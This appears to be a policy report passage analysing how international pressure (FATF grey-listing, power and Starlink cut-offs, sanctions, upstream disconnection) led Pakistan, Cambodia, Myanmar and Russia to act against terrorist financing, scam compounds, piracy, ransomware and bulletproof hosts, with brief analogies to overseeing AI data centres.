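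Sardar said he had used a standard econometric method for evaluating interventions and called his findings "indisputable", which is too strong. Any such estimate compares Pakistan's actual output with the output it would have had without the listings, which nobody can observe. The 2008 listing coincided with a global financial crisis and a Pakistani balance-of-payments crisis, and the 2018 listing coincided with another shortage of foreign currency. With only three listings in one country, it is very hard to separate their effect from that of the crises. The estimate also leaves out most of the third listing, the one that preceded the convictions.

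The true cost, though, matters less for explaining Pakistan's actions than what its ministers believed. In 2019 the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, said the country could lose $10 billion a year by staying on the list, according to EFSAS's *Research shows that FATF grey-listing from 2008 to 2019 has caused losses*. If the government believed this, it had a strong reason to comply even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right.

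### Did the listing cause the convictions?

Police arrested Saeed on 17 July 2019, less than four weeks after FATF's June warning. The court convicted him on 12 February 2020, a few days before FATF members met in Paris to consider Pakistan's final deadline, and gave him two concurrent terms of five and a half years each. More convictions followed in November and December 2020. In January 2021 another court jailed Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, Lashkar-e-Taiba's operations chief, for five years. In April 2022 Saeed received further sentences, which some news reports totalled at 31 years and others at 33. He may serve less than either total, since Pakistani courts often let several sentences run concurrently.

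The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because FATF meets three times a year and any conviction will fall within a few months of a meeting. Sajid Mir's case is better evidence. The United States wanted Mir for helping to plan the Mumbai attack, and Pakistani officials had claimed that he was dead. According to reports at the end of June 2022, a Pakistani court had quietly sentenced him to more than 15 years for terrorist financing shortly before FATF accepted that Pakistan had completed its plans. Prosecuting senior leaders had been the last outstanding item on the 2018 plan.

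The charges also match FATF's plan, which called for prosecutions for terrorist financing. India wanted Pakistan to punish the men behind the Mumbai killings, but Saeed, Lakhvi and Mir all went to prison for financing offences.

Pakistan's two earlier listings show that listing alone was not enough, since neither led to a lasting conviction of Saeed. Lakhvi, whom police had arrested in 2008 over the Mumbai attack, left prison on bail in April 2015, about six weeks after FATF took Pakistan off the list. Saeed's last house arrest ended in November 2017, when Pakistan was not on the list.

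FATF demanded more of Pakistan in 2018 than it had before. According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *AML risks in Pakistan*, the review published in 2009 had measured only whether the country's laws met the standards. The second listing brought harder demands, including the freezing of terrorists' assets. The 2018 plan also required prosecutions and sentences, so Pakistan could no longer satisfy FATF with legislation alone. Similarly, a host state could pass an AI law and never inspect a data centre, unless outsiders made inspections a condition for lifting their pressure.

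Pakistan had other reasons to act against Saeed. The United States had suspended most security aid in January 2018, and Prime Minister Imran Khan was due at the White House five days after the arrest. President Trump claimed on Twitter that American pressure had caused the arrest. The army may also have wanted to restrain the militants after a suicide bombing in Kashmir in February 2019 led India and Pakistan to exchange air strikes.

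Pakistan also needed money from the IMF, which made leaving the grey list one of the conditions of a $6 billion bailout, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. That condition was one of the ways the listing put pressure on Pakistan, so it isn't a competing explanation. The effect of American pressure is harder to separate from that of the listing, because the United States also pushed for the listing. American pressure may well explain the arrest in July 2019, but it is a weaker explanation for the three more years of prosecutions that followed the items in FATF's plan. The listing was probably the main reason Pakistan convicted these men, and almost certainly the reason it convicted them of financing offences.

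### Was compliance only formal, and was the listing political?

Critics say Pakistan did just enough to get off the list. Their best example is Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed, another militant group under UN sanctions. India accuses him of organising several attacks, including the 2019 bombing in Kashmir. Pakistan never imprisoned him under either action plan. Its officials say he has been in Afghanistan since 2019, which the Taliban deny.

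FATF's president at the time, T. Raja Kumar, said that a team had verified Pakistan's reforms and found the commitment and capacity to sustain them, according to Daily Times' *After over 4 years, Pakistan removed from FATF's grey list*. However, a visit can only establish what is in place at the time. In October 2025 his successor, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said that countries that had left the grey list were not "bulletproof" against criminals and terrorists, according to The Hans India's *FATF warns Pakistan, says exit from 'greylist' not gives it immunity*.

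Saeed's case has so far been harder to reverse than the earlier ones. In 2024, more than a year after Pakistan left the list, the UN sanctions committee recorded that he was in custody, serving sentences that totalled 78 years. But in July 2026 Indian investigators charged him with directing the April 2025 attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir, which killed 26 people, according to DNA's *Will Pakistan return to FATF Grey List?* (2026). No court has tested the charge, but if it is true, Pakistan met FATF's demand without ending the danger he posed.

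The complaint that the listing was political is at least half right. The Institute of South Asian Studies (2018) quotes commentators who placed the listing in "the larger picture of US-Pakistan relations". The order of events supports them, because FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018 but the experts conducting its regular peer review did not visit until October (FATF, *Pakistan's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, 2019). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, reportedly told party colleagues in 2021 that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list.

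But the weaknesses were real. According to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadows, But Watching The FATF Horizon*, the assessors rated Pakistan fully compliant with one of the 40 Recommendations, largely compliant with nine, partially compliant with 26 and non-compliant with four. FATF also lists countries on good terms with the United States, such as Iceland in 2019. Politics doesn't explain Pakistan's poor ratings, though it helps explain why FATF listed the country when it did, and perhaps why it pressed so hard for prosecutions.

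### Pakistan since its removal

Pakistan remained off the grey list after FATF's October 2026 meeting. Outlook India's *India Likely to Push for Pakistan’s Return to FATF Grey List* had reported that India was expected to press for a fourth listing at the meeting, using videos that allegedly show Pakistani officials at militants' funerals. India raised Pakistan's failure to act against Azhar at the meeting, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *FATF chief*. FATF's new president, Giles Thomson, would not discuss the confidential talks but said that Pakistan was continuing its reforms with the APG, which would evaluate it again "in a few years".

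Until then, FATF's influence over Pakistan depends largely on the possibility of another listing. The United States, which led the effort to list Pakistan in 2018, may be less willing to do so again because Pakistan has been improving relations with the Trump administration.

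## Cambodia and Myanmar: power cuts, sanctions and arrests against scam compounds

Scam compounds are guarded sites from which workers defraud people abroad over the internet. Some of the largest developed in Cambodia, whose government controls its territory, and in borderlands of Myanmar controlled by armed groups. A compound needs electricity, an internet connection and a way to move money, so outsiders have tried to cut these off as well as pressing the host governments. Between 2023 and 2026 the pressure closed many compounds and freed thousands of people, but some gangs moved and continued operating.

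### Who works in the compounds and who protects them

Many workers arrive expecting an office job. According to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*, recruiters promise them well-paid work in customer service or tech support, and the gangs then hold them against their will, take their documents and beat them. Other workers come willingly.

A scammer typically poses as a friend or lover online, sometimes for months, and then recommends an investment site that the gang secretly controls. Once the victim has no money left to pay in, the scammer disappears. Scammers call this "pig butchering" because they fatten the victim first. The US government estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scam operations in Southeast Asia in 2024, two-thirds more than the year before.

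The US State Department reported in 2025 that senior Cambodian officials and business leaders were allegedly involved in the scams and profited from them, according to Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*. Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born chairman of the Prince Group, one of the country's biggest conglomerates, gave the government more than $18 million and in 2020 became an adviser to Hun Sen, then prime minister, with the rank of minister. He also advised Hun Sen's son and successor, Hun Manet. Hun Manet later said that the government "did not know that he was the kingpin" and denied any collusion, the German broadcaster DW reported.

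Scam compounds bring in enough money to make a government hesitate to act against them. Asia Sentinel cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Cambodia's compounds take in $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year, or as much as 60 per cent of the country's GDP. The percentage looks too high, since the World Bank put Cambodia's GDP at about $46 billion in 2024, but even $12.5 billion would be more than a quarter of that.

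Myanmar has been in civil war since the military seized power in 2021. *As Myanmar's Civil War Drives Global Scam Industry* (Seneviratne, 2026) cites a BBC analysis that found the junta controls only about 21 per cent of the territory, while resistance forces and ethnic militias hold 42 per cent. The best-known scam compounds, KK Park and Shwe Kokko, are near the town of Myawaddy on the Thai border. The Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with the military, dominates that area. The compounds further south are on land held by a smaller militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA).

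### China's warrants and the 2023 offensive

The first big success against the compounds came in Kokang, a mostly Chinese-speaking region of northern Myanmar on the Chinese border. A few families allied with the Myanmar military ran the region and profited from the compounds in its capital, Laukkaing. Many of the scam victims and many of the captive workers were Chinese. Beijing pressed the junta to close the compounds, but it did little.

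On 27 October 2023, three ethnic armies attacked the junta's forces across northern Myanmar. They said one of their aims was to end online fraud. One of the armies had ruled Kokang until the military drove it out in 2009. China publicly called for a ceasefire, but many analysts believe it tolerated the offensive, because it has great influence over these armies and did little at first to restrain them.

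On 12 November 2023 Chinese police issued arrest warrants for Ming Xuechang, the head of one of the Kokang families, and three of his relatives. Within days the junta handed over the relatives and announced that Ming had killed himself. Chinese police said that by late November Myanmar's authorities had handed over 31,000 fraud suspects. They issued warrants for ten more people in December. The rebels took Laukkaing in early January 2024, and China then brokered a ceasefire. At the end of January the junta sent ten more suspects to China, including the former head of Kokang's administration.

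This campaign had a lasting effect in Kokang. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, notes that the crackdown closed most of Laukkaing's scam operations. China has since tried and executed some of the operators. But much of the industry moved to Myawaddy and Cambodia, where China could not easily repeat the method. In Kokang, China could rely on a rebel army on its border that already wanted the territory and was willing to expel the gangs.

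### Thailand cuts the electricity

Thailand sold electricity to several Myanmar border towns, and the scam compounds around Myawaddy used some of it. In January 2025 criminals lured a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, to Thailand and took him across the border to a compound. Thai police got him back within days, but Chinese tourists cancelled holidays in Thailand, and Beijing pressed the Thai government to act. On 5 February Thailand cut the electricity at five points along the border, including Myawaddy and Payathonzu, and stopped supplying fuel and internet service.

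The compounds could afford generators and smuggled fuel, but many households in the same towns could not. The gangs turned to satellites for internet access. The cut therefore made scamming more expensive but did not stop it.

In the following weeks the militias let thousands of workers go. Reuters' *Over 5,300 people trapped in Myanmar scam centres near Thai border* reports that the Thai-led effort brought about 5,000 people out of the Myawaddy area. The power cut was probably only part of the reason. Thai investigators were also seeking an arrest warrant for Saw Chit Thu, the commander of the Karen Border Guard Force, and Chinese police officials had come to the border to arrange flights home for their citizens. Within months, satellite pictures showed that construction had resumed at KK Park.

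Myanmar's military gives higher figures over a longer period. It said it detained 12,586 foreigners over online scams between 30 January and 23 November 2025 and deported 9,978 of them through Thailand, according to OpIndia's *Myanmar military blows up online scam centres in Myawaddy* (2025). These totals do not separate captives from willing scammers.

An AI data centre needs far more power than a scam compound's laptops and phones, so smuggled diesel would be a much poorer substitute for a lost grid connection.

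### SpaceX disables Starlink terminals

Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, lets a compound get online without a cable from Thailand. By mid-2025 photographs showed rows of Starlink dishes on the roofs at KK Park, although Starlink had no licence to operate in Myanmar. On 22 October SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres. It could do this remotely, without permission from the junta or the militias.

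The effect of SpaceX's shutdown is hard to isolate because the military had raided KK Park a few days earlier. More than 1,500 people fled from there into Thailand, and the military said its troops had demolished 217 of the site's 635 illegal buildings by 23 November. In Shwe Kokko, soldiers seized another 101 Starlink routers between 18 and 23 November, a month after SpaceX's announcement. The company may have already disabled these, or the gangs may have bought new ones. Nobody outside the gangs knows how long the compounds were offline.

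SpaceX acted eight months after Thailand, though it could have acted much earlier. By then, satellite internet had become the compounds' main way around the Thai cut-off. If the two had acted in the same week, the gangs would have had to replace both connections at once.

### Sanctions on Prince and the exclusion of Huione

The United States and Britain targeted the industry's owners and their money. On 14 October 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies that it linked to the Prince Group, which it accused of running at least ten compounds in Cambodia with forced labour. American companies and citizens had to freeze any property they held that belonged to those sanctioned, and stop doing business with them. The freeze also covered any company of which sanctioned people owned at least half. Britain sanctioned Chen and his main associates on the same day.

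Prosecutors in New York charged Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They also asked a court to let the government keep about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion, according to the U.S. Justice Department. Other countries then seized and froze assets together worth billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. These sums are far larger than anything the police found in the compounds.

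The Treasury used a different power against the Huione Group, a payments conglomerate in Phnom Penh. Huione also ran an online marketplace whose sellers offered money laundering and, according to the analytics company Elliptic, electric batons and shackles for controlling workers. FinCEN found that Huione had received at least $4 billion in criminal money between August 2021 and January 2025. FinCEN specified the source of less than a tenth of that sum: about $300 million from online scams, $36 million from fake investments and $37 million from North Korean hackers.

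Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury name a foreign bank or payment company a "primary money laundering concern" if it has reasonable grounds, even if no court has convicted anyone. The Treasury can then choose among five measures. Four make American banks keep more records or report more about the company's transactions. The fifth, which the Treasury chose for Huione, lets it forbid American banks to keep a correspondent account for the company, a dollar account like those that Pakistan's banks hold abroad.

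Huione had no correspondent account in the United States. It got its dollars through foreign banks that had one, sometimes through several layers of intermediaries, a practice called nesting. The rule therefore puts pressure on those banks. American banks must screen payments for Huione's name and warn any foreign bank they believe is serving it. A foreign bank that still lets Huione use its correspondent account may lose the account, and most banks would rather give up one customer than their access to dollars. Washington can therefore reach a company that has no offices in the United States without asking the company's host government.

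The method works less well on cryptocurrency, because a transfer between two digital wallets needs no bank. FinCEN proposed excluding Huione in May 2025. The analytics company Global Ledger counted more than $10 billion in transactions involving Huione's wallets between 1 May and 17 June, all in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The final rule did not take effect until 17 November, so this count shows only that the announcement did not scare customers away. Huione had also launched its own dollar-pegged currency, which it advertised as "unfreezable", after another issuer froze $29 million in a Huione wallet in July 2024.

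Huione got around the restrictions mainly by changing its name. Cambodia's central bank had revoked the licence of its payments arm, Huione Pay, by March 2025, but in June it licensed a company called H-Pay. FinCEN (2026) reports that H-Pay took over Huione Pay's headquarters and branches, and that a journalist who called a Huione hotline was told to use H-Pay's app. One scam compound made H-Pay compulsory for payments on site. After the messaging service Telegram banned Huione's marketplace, the marketplace announced that it was closing and sent its customers to a similar market in which it had bought a stake.

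By December 2025 H-Pay's customers had rushed to withdraw their money, and a note on the door of its headquarters offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The American sanctions probably helped cause the run, because depositors could see that Huione's businesses might soon be unable to pay them. The central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026.

FinCEN could have dealt with the new names sooner. In 2025 a member of the public suggested that the rule expressly cover any company Huione set up to replace itself, and FinCEN answered that this was unnecessary. In June 2026 it proposed amending the rule to add H-Pay and any "successor entity", meaning anyone who takes over Huione's assets or continues its business under a new name. Rules that name particular AI companies or data-centre operators would need a clause like this from the start.

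### Cambodia gives up Chen Zhi

On 6 January 2026 Cambodian police arrested Chen and two other Chinese men and handed them over to China. Cambodia acted at China's request after months of joint investigation, according to the Cambodian state news agency AKP (*Founder and Chairman of Prince Group Arrested*, 2026). A Chinese police team escorted Chen to China the next day (Yang, *China brings back alleged gambling, fraud kingpin from Cambodia*, 2026). The king had revoked Chen's Cambodian citizenship. On 8 January the central bank put Prince Bank into liquidation (Seoung, *National Bank Liquidates Prince Bank After Tycoon Extradition*, 2026).

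The United States had publicly charged Chen, but Cambodia handed him to China. This was a natural choice, since China is Cambodia's closest major partner and Chen was born there. It may also have suited Phnom Penh, because a trial in New York could have exposed his dealings with Cambodian politicians in open court. Qaddafi had similar reason to fear what a Lockerbie trial might uncover.

American and Chinese pressure probably reinforced each other. After the American sanctions, foreign banks and governments were freezing Chen's property, which made him a liability to his protectors. China then offered Cambodia a way to get rid of him without handing him to the United States. Cambodia at first reacted defensively to the sanctions on Prince, according to Asia Sentinel, but less than three months later it arrested Chen, Prince's chairman.

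### Cambodia's crackdown and its doubters

The Cambodian government says its crackdown began in July 2025, before the American sanctions, but the largest exodus from the compounds followed Chen's arrest. By February 2026 the government had sealed about 190 sites, arrested 173 senior crime figures and deported 11,000 workers, according to Business Today's *Cambodia seals 190 alleged scam centres in sweeping crackdown on fraud networks* (2026). China, the United States and South Korea were all demanding action. Thailand had also applied military pressure, with its troops bombing and occupying a compound on disputed land during a border conflict in December 2025.

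The raids did not always catch the people working in the compounds. At a casino complex in Kampot province, police showed journalists rooms full of computers, scripts for deceiving Thai victims and a fake Indian police station, but they had arrested nobody inside. Between 6,000 and 7,000 workers had walked out after police detained the alleged boss, and the provincial police chief said his roughly 1,300 police and military police could not have stopped them. Elsewhere, people left before the raids, apparently after tip-offs, and a source quoted by Agence France-Presse called the departures "anti-crime theater". Amnesty International called the situation of the thousands who fled a "humanitarian crisis".

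Cambodian officials have made large claims with little evidence. In February Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge of the campaign, said scam activity had fallen by half since the start of the year but did not explain how he had measured it, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia claims its crackdown has halved online scam activity* (2026). The Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reported that the government announced in August that no compounds remained. In late September it still had not published a full list of the sites it had raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). Without a full list, outsiders can't check whether a site is still closed or whether the police left some owners alone.

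Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 the authorities had raided 972 sites, deported 23,760 foreigners and frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts. Most of those sites must have been small, because the government counts only 86 large centres among those it has closed. Xinhua reports 5,032 suspects charged and in custody by the end of October, but *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports 5,778 by the end of September, although both figures come from Chhay Sinarith.

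Still, the government has taken real action. It has revoked 18 casino licences and pursued 15 officials and law-enforcement officers suspected of helping the gangs. Deporting more than 23,000 people must have disrupted an industry that, by a UN estimate, employed at least 100,000. But the Cambodian authorities warn that gangs are moving to flats, guesthouses, cafés and vehicles, where the police will find them harder to spot. The industry has also recovered from a crackdown before. Cambodia banned online gambling in 2019 under apparent pressure from Beijing, and an estimated 450,000 Chinese people had left by 2020, but the compounds then grew larger than ever.

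Some members of the elite have suffered more than others. Chen was a foreigner by birth, so the government could strip him of his citizenship and fly him out of the country. The Treasury has also sanctioned two well-connected Cambodians, the tycoon Ly Yong Phat in September 2024 and the senator Kok An in April 2026. Prosecuting them at home would be a harder test of the government's intentions.

### Myanmar's militias and the next valley

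Myanmar's junta also blows up buildings for publicity. It announced on 6 July 2026 that it had demolished 69 at Shwe Kokko. Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar's Myawaddy Despite Junta's Staged Crackdowns* reports that residents called this political theatre, meant to protect the businesses that the military and the Border Guard Force share. The demolitions deprive the gangs of buildings but do not appear to have reduced the militia's income much.

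The junta has even less control in the DKBA's territory. That month, junta officials told DKBA leaders to clear the scam compounds from their land. The operators responded by moving from Kyaukkhet, south of Myawaddy, to Payathonzu, according to Karen News' *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026). Thailand had cut off Payathonzu's electricity in February 2025, and the gangs brought generators. Residents saw hundreds of workers building new compounds around the clock.

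A Thai-based network of aid groups estimated in June that militias near the border were still holding more than 5,300 people, Reuters reported, many of them at four sites in DKBA territory. By September, fighting between the junta and the Karen resistance was pushing the scam gangs deeper into that territory, according to Burma News International's *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes*.

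Cambodia's government was unwilling for years to close the compounds, but outsiders could press it because the country has banks, foreign trade and a powerful ally in China. Myanmar's junta couldn't close compounds on land it didn't govern, so the outsiders who achieved most in Myanmar dealt directly with whoever controlled the land or supplied the site, as China did in Kokang and Thailand did around Myawaddy. A large AI data centre would almost certainly be built in a country more like Cambodia, since few investors would put billions of dollars' worth of chips in a militia's territory.

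## Russia: pressure over music piracy, ransomware and criminal web hosts

Russia can veto any UN Security Council sanctions against it, so nobody can press it the way the Council pressed Libya. Other governments have still wanted it to act against music piracy and cybercrime. In 2006 the United States wanted Russia to close a music website, which closed while Russia was trying to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2021 the United States wanted Russia to arrest ransomware gangs, and Russia arrested members of one gang while it was negotiating with Washington over Ukraine. More recently, Western governments have wanted to shut down Russian web hosts that serve criminals. Russia has done little about these hosts, so other governments have tried to put them out of business without its help.

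### AllOfMP3 and entry to the World Trade Organization

AllOfMP3 was a Moscow site that sold music without the record companies' consent. iTnews' *Russia shuts down AllOfMP3.com* reported that songs cost 10 to 20 US cents, compared with 99 cents on Apple's iTunes, and that the site claimed more than 5.5 million users. The operator, Mediaservices, said it had licences from Russian royalty-collection agencies, but the record companies said those agencies had no right to license their music. An October 2006 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Face the music*, noted that the site sold more than 40 Beatles albums, although the band had never let anyone sell its songs online.

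The editorial also contrasted Russia with Italy, where authorities had quickly closed an Italian version of the site, and Germany, where a court had issued an injunction against AllOfMP3's sales in the country. Mediaservices, which was in Moscow, ignored the injunction. The Russian authorities had "essentially shrugged" at several years of complaints.

The US government, unlike the record companies, could offer Russia help in joining the WTO. A country that wants to join has to negotiate terms with the existing members, and Russia had been doing so for more than a decade. In 2006 Susan Schwab, the US trade representative, said that Russia should close AllOfMP3 if it wanted to join. Her letter of 19 November 2006 to the Russian trade minister, German Gref, set out what Russia would do about piracy. Intellectual Property Watch's *US-Russia Bilateral WTO Deal Pushes New Standards For IP Protection*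 (2006) asked whether the letter was binding on its own or only a step towards membership. This made little practical difference, because Russia still had to finish the WTO talks, and the United States could hold them up.

The site also lost much of its ability to take payments, because Visa and MasterCard had cut it off by November 2006. The blog post *US Russian WTO talks deal done on net* (postmanpatel, 2006) attributed this to American pressure on the card companies. The loss hurt the business without any help from Russia, but AllOfMP3 stayed open. Science Business' *Intellectual property, Russia and the MP3 site* reported that after the trade deal, the site expanded its defence, claiming that its sales were legal under both Russian and American law.

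AllOfMP3 went offline in July 2007, more than seven months after Schwab's letter. Its owners had a nearly identical shop, MP3Sparks, ready to replace it. In August a Moscow court acquitted Denis Kvasov, a former head of Mediaservices, and the company announced that AllOfMP3 would reopen. A spokesman for the US trade representative warned that Russia could not join the WTO if it did, according to Techdirt's *US Says WTO Won't Let In Russia If Allofmp3 Comes Back* (2007). Techdirt, an opinion blog, thought that Washington should not intervene in a private dispute. AllOfMP3 never came back as a major shop, and Russia joined the WTO in August 2012.

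American pressure is the best explanation for the closure. Russia had left the site alone for years, and its own court found no crime, so domestic law does not explain the timing. But Russia did little more than the United States had specifically asked for, and the same owners could go on selling music under another name. The United States also could no longer threaten to keep Russia out of the WTO after Russia joined in 2012, though it could then bring complaints against Russia under WTO rules.

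### The arrests of REvil members

Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. Many of the gangs that use it are Russian-speaking, and Russian police rarely pursued those that attacked only foreigners. On 7 May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many petrol stations in the south-east ran out of fuel.

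President Joe Biden raised the problem with President Vladimir Putin when they met in Geneva in June. He gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure, such as energy and water supply, that he wanted off limits to hackers. In early July REvil, another Russian-speaking gang, attacked Kaseya, an American software company, and through it locked the computers of as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden phoned Putin to demand action and suggested afterwards that his government might attack the gangs' servers itself. The United States later ran an operation to disrupt REvil, as SecurityWeek notes.

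On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced raids on 14 suspected members of REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

Russian forces invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later, and cooperation on cybercrime soon ended. Eight of the suspects remained in custody. In October 2024 a court gave four of them between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another four received five years each, but the court released them immediately because of the time they had already spent in detention, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). The court had convicted them of trading in stolen card data and using malicious software. The case did not concern REvil's best-known ransomware attacks,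 although its victims were mainly American, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

Russia is not known to have extradited any of the suspects, and its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Jones (2025), in the technology site The Register, suggests that there may have been no extraditions because talks between Russia and the United States broke down, but the United States could hardly have expected any even if the talks had gone well. Polish authorities, by contrast, arrested a Ukrainian member of REvil, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, at their border in 2021 and sent him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison and ordered him to repay $16 million.

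### Pressure or Russian interest?

There is good evidence that American pressure mattered. The FSB cited the American request, and Russia had no obvious domestic reason to raid this particular gang. *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024), a post on a blog whose author had been in touch with gang members, says that Russia arrested its own nationals only because Biden had urged Putin to act.

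But Biden had been pressing Putin since June, and Russia did not carry out the raids until January. In the week of the raids, Russian diplomats met American and NATO officials to discuss Russia's demand that NATO stop expanding. More than 100,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine's border, and Washington was threatening severe sanctions if they crossed it. Russia gave up little by making the arrests, which let it remind the Americans that it could be useful to them. The arrests may also have been a warning of what the Americans would lose if the talks failed.

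These explanations are compatible. The American requests probably determined whom the FSB arrested, and Russia's interest in the talks probably determined the timing. After the invasion, Russia had little to gain from pleasing Washington on cybercrime, and it made no comparable round of arrests at American request.

The prison sentences are harder to explain this way. If the arrests had been purely for show, Russia could have quietly released the men in the spring of 2022. SecurityWeek notes that questions arose after the invasion over whether they would be prosecuted or freed. But Russia held them for years, which the blog post calls even more surprising than the arrests. Perhaps the prosecutors carried on with a case they had started. The card-fraud charges may have been the ones they could prove without American evidence, though the prosecutors may also have had little interest in punishing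 attacks on American companies.

### How sanctioned web hosts kept running

A web host rents out computers permanently connected to the internet. Most hosts remove a customer if the police or a victim has a valid complaint. A bulletproof host ignores such complaints and advertises that it does. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* points out that a host may have honourable reasons for resisting the authorities, for example in a country with strong censorship.

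Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, told users of a criminal forum that they could use its servers for all illegal activities except child abuse material and terrorism. American prosecutors say it knowingly hosted child abuse material as well. In March 2026 it began selling an "additional protection plan". Virtualine promised that if the police made an official request about a customer, it would move that customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

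In 2025, Western governments sanctioned several hosts of this kind. The United States, Britain and Australia began in February with Zservers, a Russian company that had leased internet addresses to affiliates of the ransomware gang LockBit, according to the law firm Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned two more Russian hosts, Aeza in July and Media Land in November. The EU did not sanction Media Land and its owner until July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian-linked cyber attackers, asset freezes coordinated with UK*.

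The American sanctions were the same kind as those on Cambodia's Prince Group. A host whose staff and customers are in Russia, and whose customers pay in cryptocurrency, may not lose much from them. But it needs foreign companies to carry its traffic or rent it space, and these companies have to check whether they are dealing with a sanctioned party. The host can make that check harder by changing its name.

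Researchers can see some of these changes because networks have to identify themselves publicly. Every server on the internet has a numerical address, and hosts hold these addresses in blocks. Any sizeable network also has an autonomous system number, which other networks use to decide where to send traffic. Anyone can see when a block of addresses moves from one number to another.

The United States sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025. On 20 July the security company Silent Push saw Aeza's IP address blocks begin to move to a network belonging to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. That network was ten days old and soon held more than 2,100 addresses, according to HEAL Security. Hypercore was not sanctioned until November, about four months after the move began, when the United States and Britain listed it as a front for Aeza, as Willkie (2025) reports.

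Stark Industries moved before the EU had even listed it. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered the company in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and pro-Russian hackers used it to attack European websites. In practice its customers were dealing with the brothers' Moldovan company, PQ.Hosting. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*, a study by an American security company, used public registration records to reconstruct what the brothers did:

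- In mid-April 2025 Stark transferred many of its Russian address blocks to UFO Hosting, a Moscow company founded that February.
- On 8 May the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reported from a leaked document that the EU planned to sanction the brothers. By 16 May a newly registered PQ.Hosting entity held Stark's network number.
- On 20 May the EU listed Stark and the brothers.
- On 29 May PQ.Hosting announced that it had become THE.Hosting, under new owners. The company behind the new name was WorkTitans, a Dutch firm that presented itself as a recruitment agency.

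The brothers had probably expected sanctions even without the leak, because most of the transfers to Moscow took place more than three weeks before it. GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* instead emphasises the twelve days' warning that the leak gave them. The EU also left them a gap by not sanctioning PQ.Hosting, according to Recorded Future, which reproduces the EU's entries. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) says that PQ.Hosting was sanctioned.

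Recorded Future concluded that the listing was "largely ineffective" and caused no significant or lasting disruption. This is a fair reading of the network records, but they do not show how many customers left or whether the new companies had to pay more for their connections. Companies paid to monitor such networks also have some interest in stressing how persistent the networks are. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the sanctions made Stark or Aeza stop operating.

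Scam gangs in Southeast Asia had to rebuild in another valley when they moved, but Stark could change its owners and registrations while many of its machines stayed where they were. A company serving an AI model from rented computers might be able to do the same.

### Cutting off a host's upstream networks

A hosting company reaches the rest of the internet through one or more larger networks, called its upstream networks, which it pays to carry its traffic. The company announces its addresses to its upstreams, which pass them on to neighbouring networks until networks everywhere have a route to the company. If every upstream stops passing on the addresses, the company's servers keep running but nobody outside can reach them.

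The best-known example is McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. Criminals used its servers to control huge numbers of infected home computers, which sent much of the world's spam. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post reporter, took researchers' findings to McColo's two main upstream networks, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, and both disconnected it on 11 November. Neither needed a court order, because a carrier can usually drop a customer that breaks its terms of service.

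Spam fell by more than half almost immediately, and some email-filtering companies measured a drop of about three-quarters. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, and spammers used those hours to regain control of some of the infected computers. By the following spring spam was back to roughly its old level. The carriers had put McColo out of business, but people's home computers were still infected, and the spammers needed only new servers to control them.

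McColo was easier to cut off than a host in Russia would be, because it was in the United States and its carriers were American companies that worried about their reputations. A Russian host can buy its connection from a Russian carrier that has no reason to drop it. Foreign networks could refuse traffic from that carrier, but that would also cut off its innocent customers.

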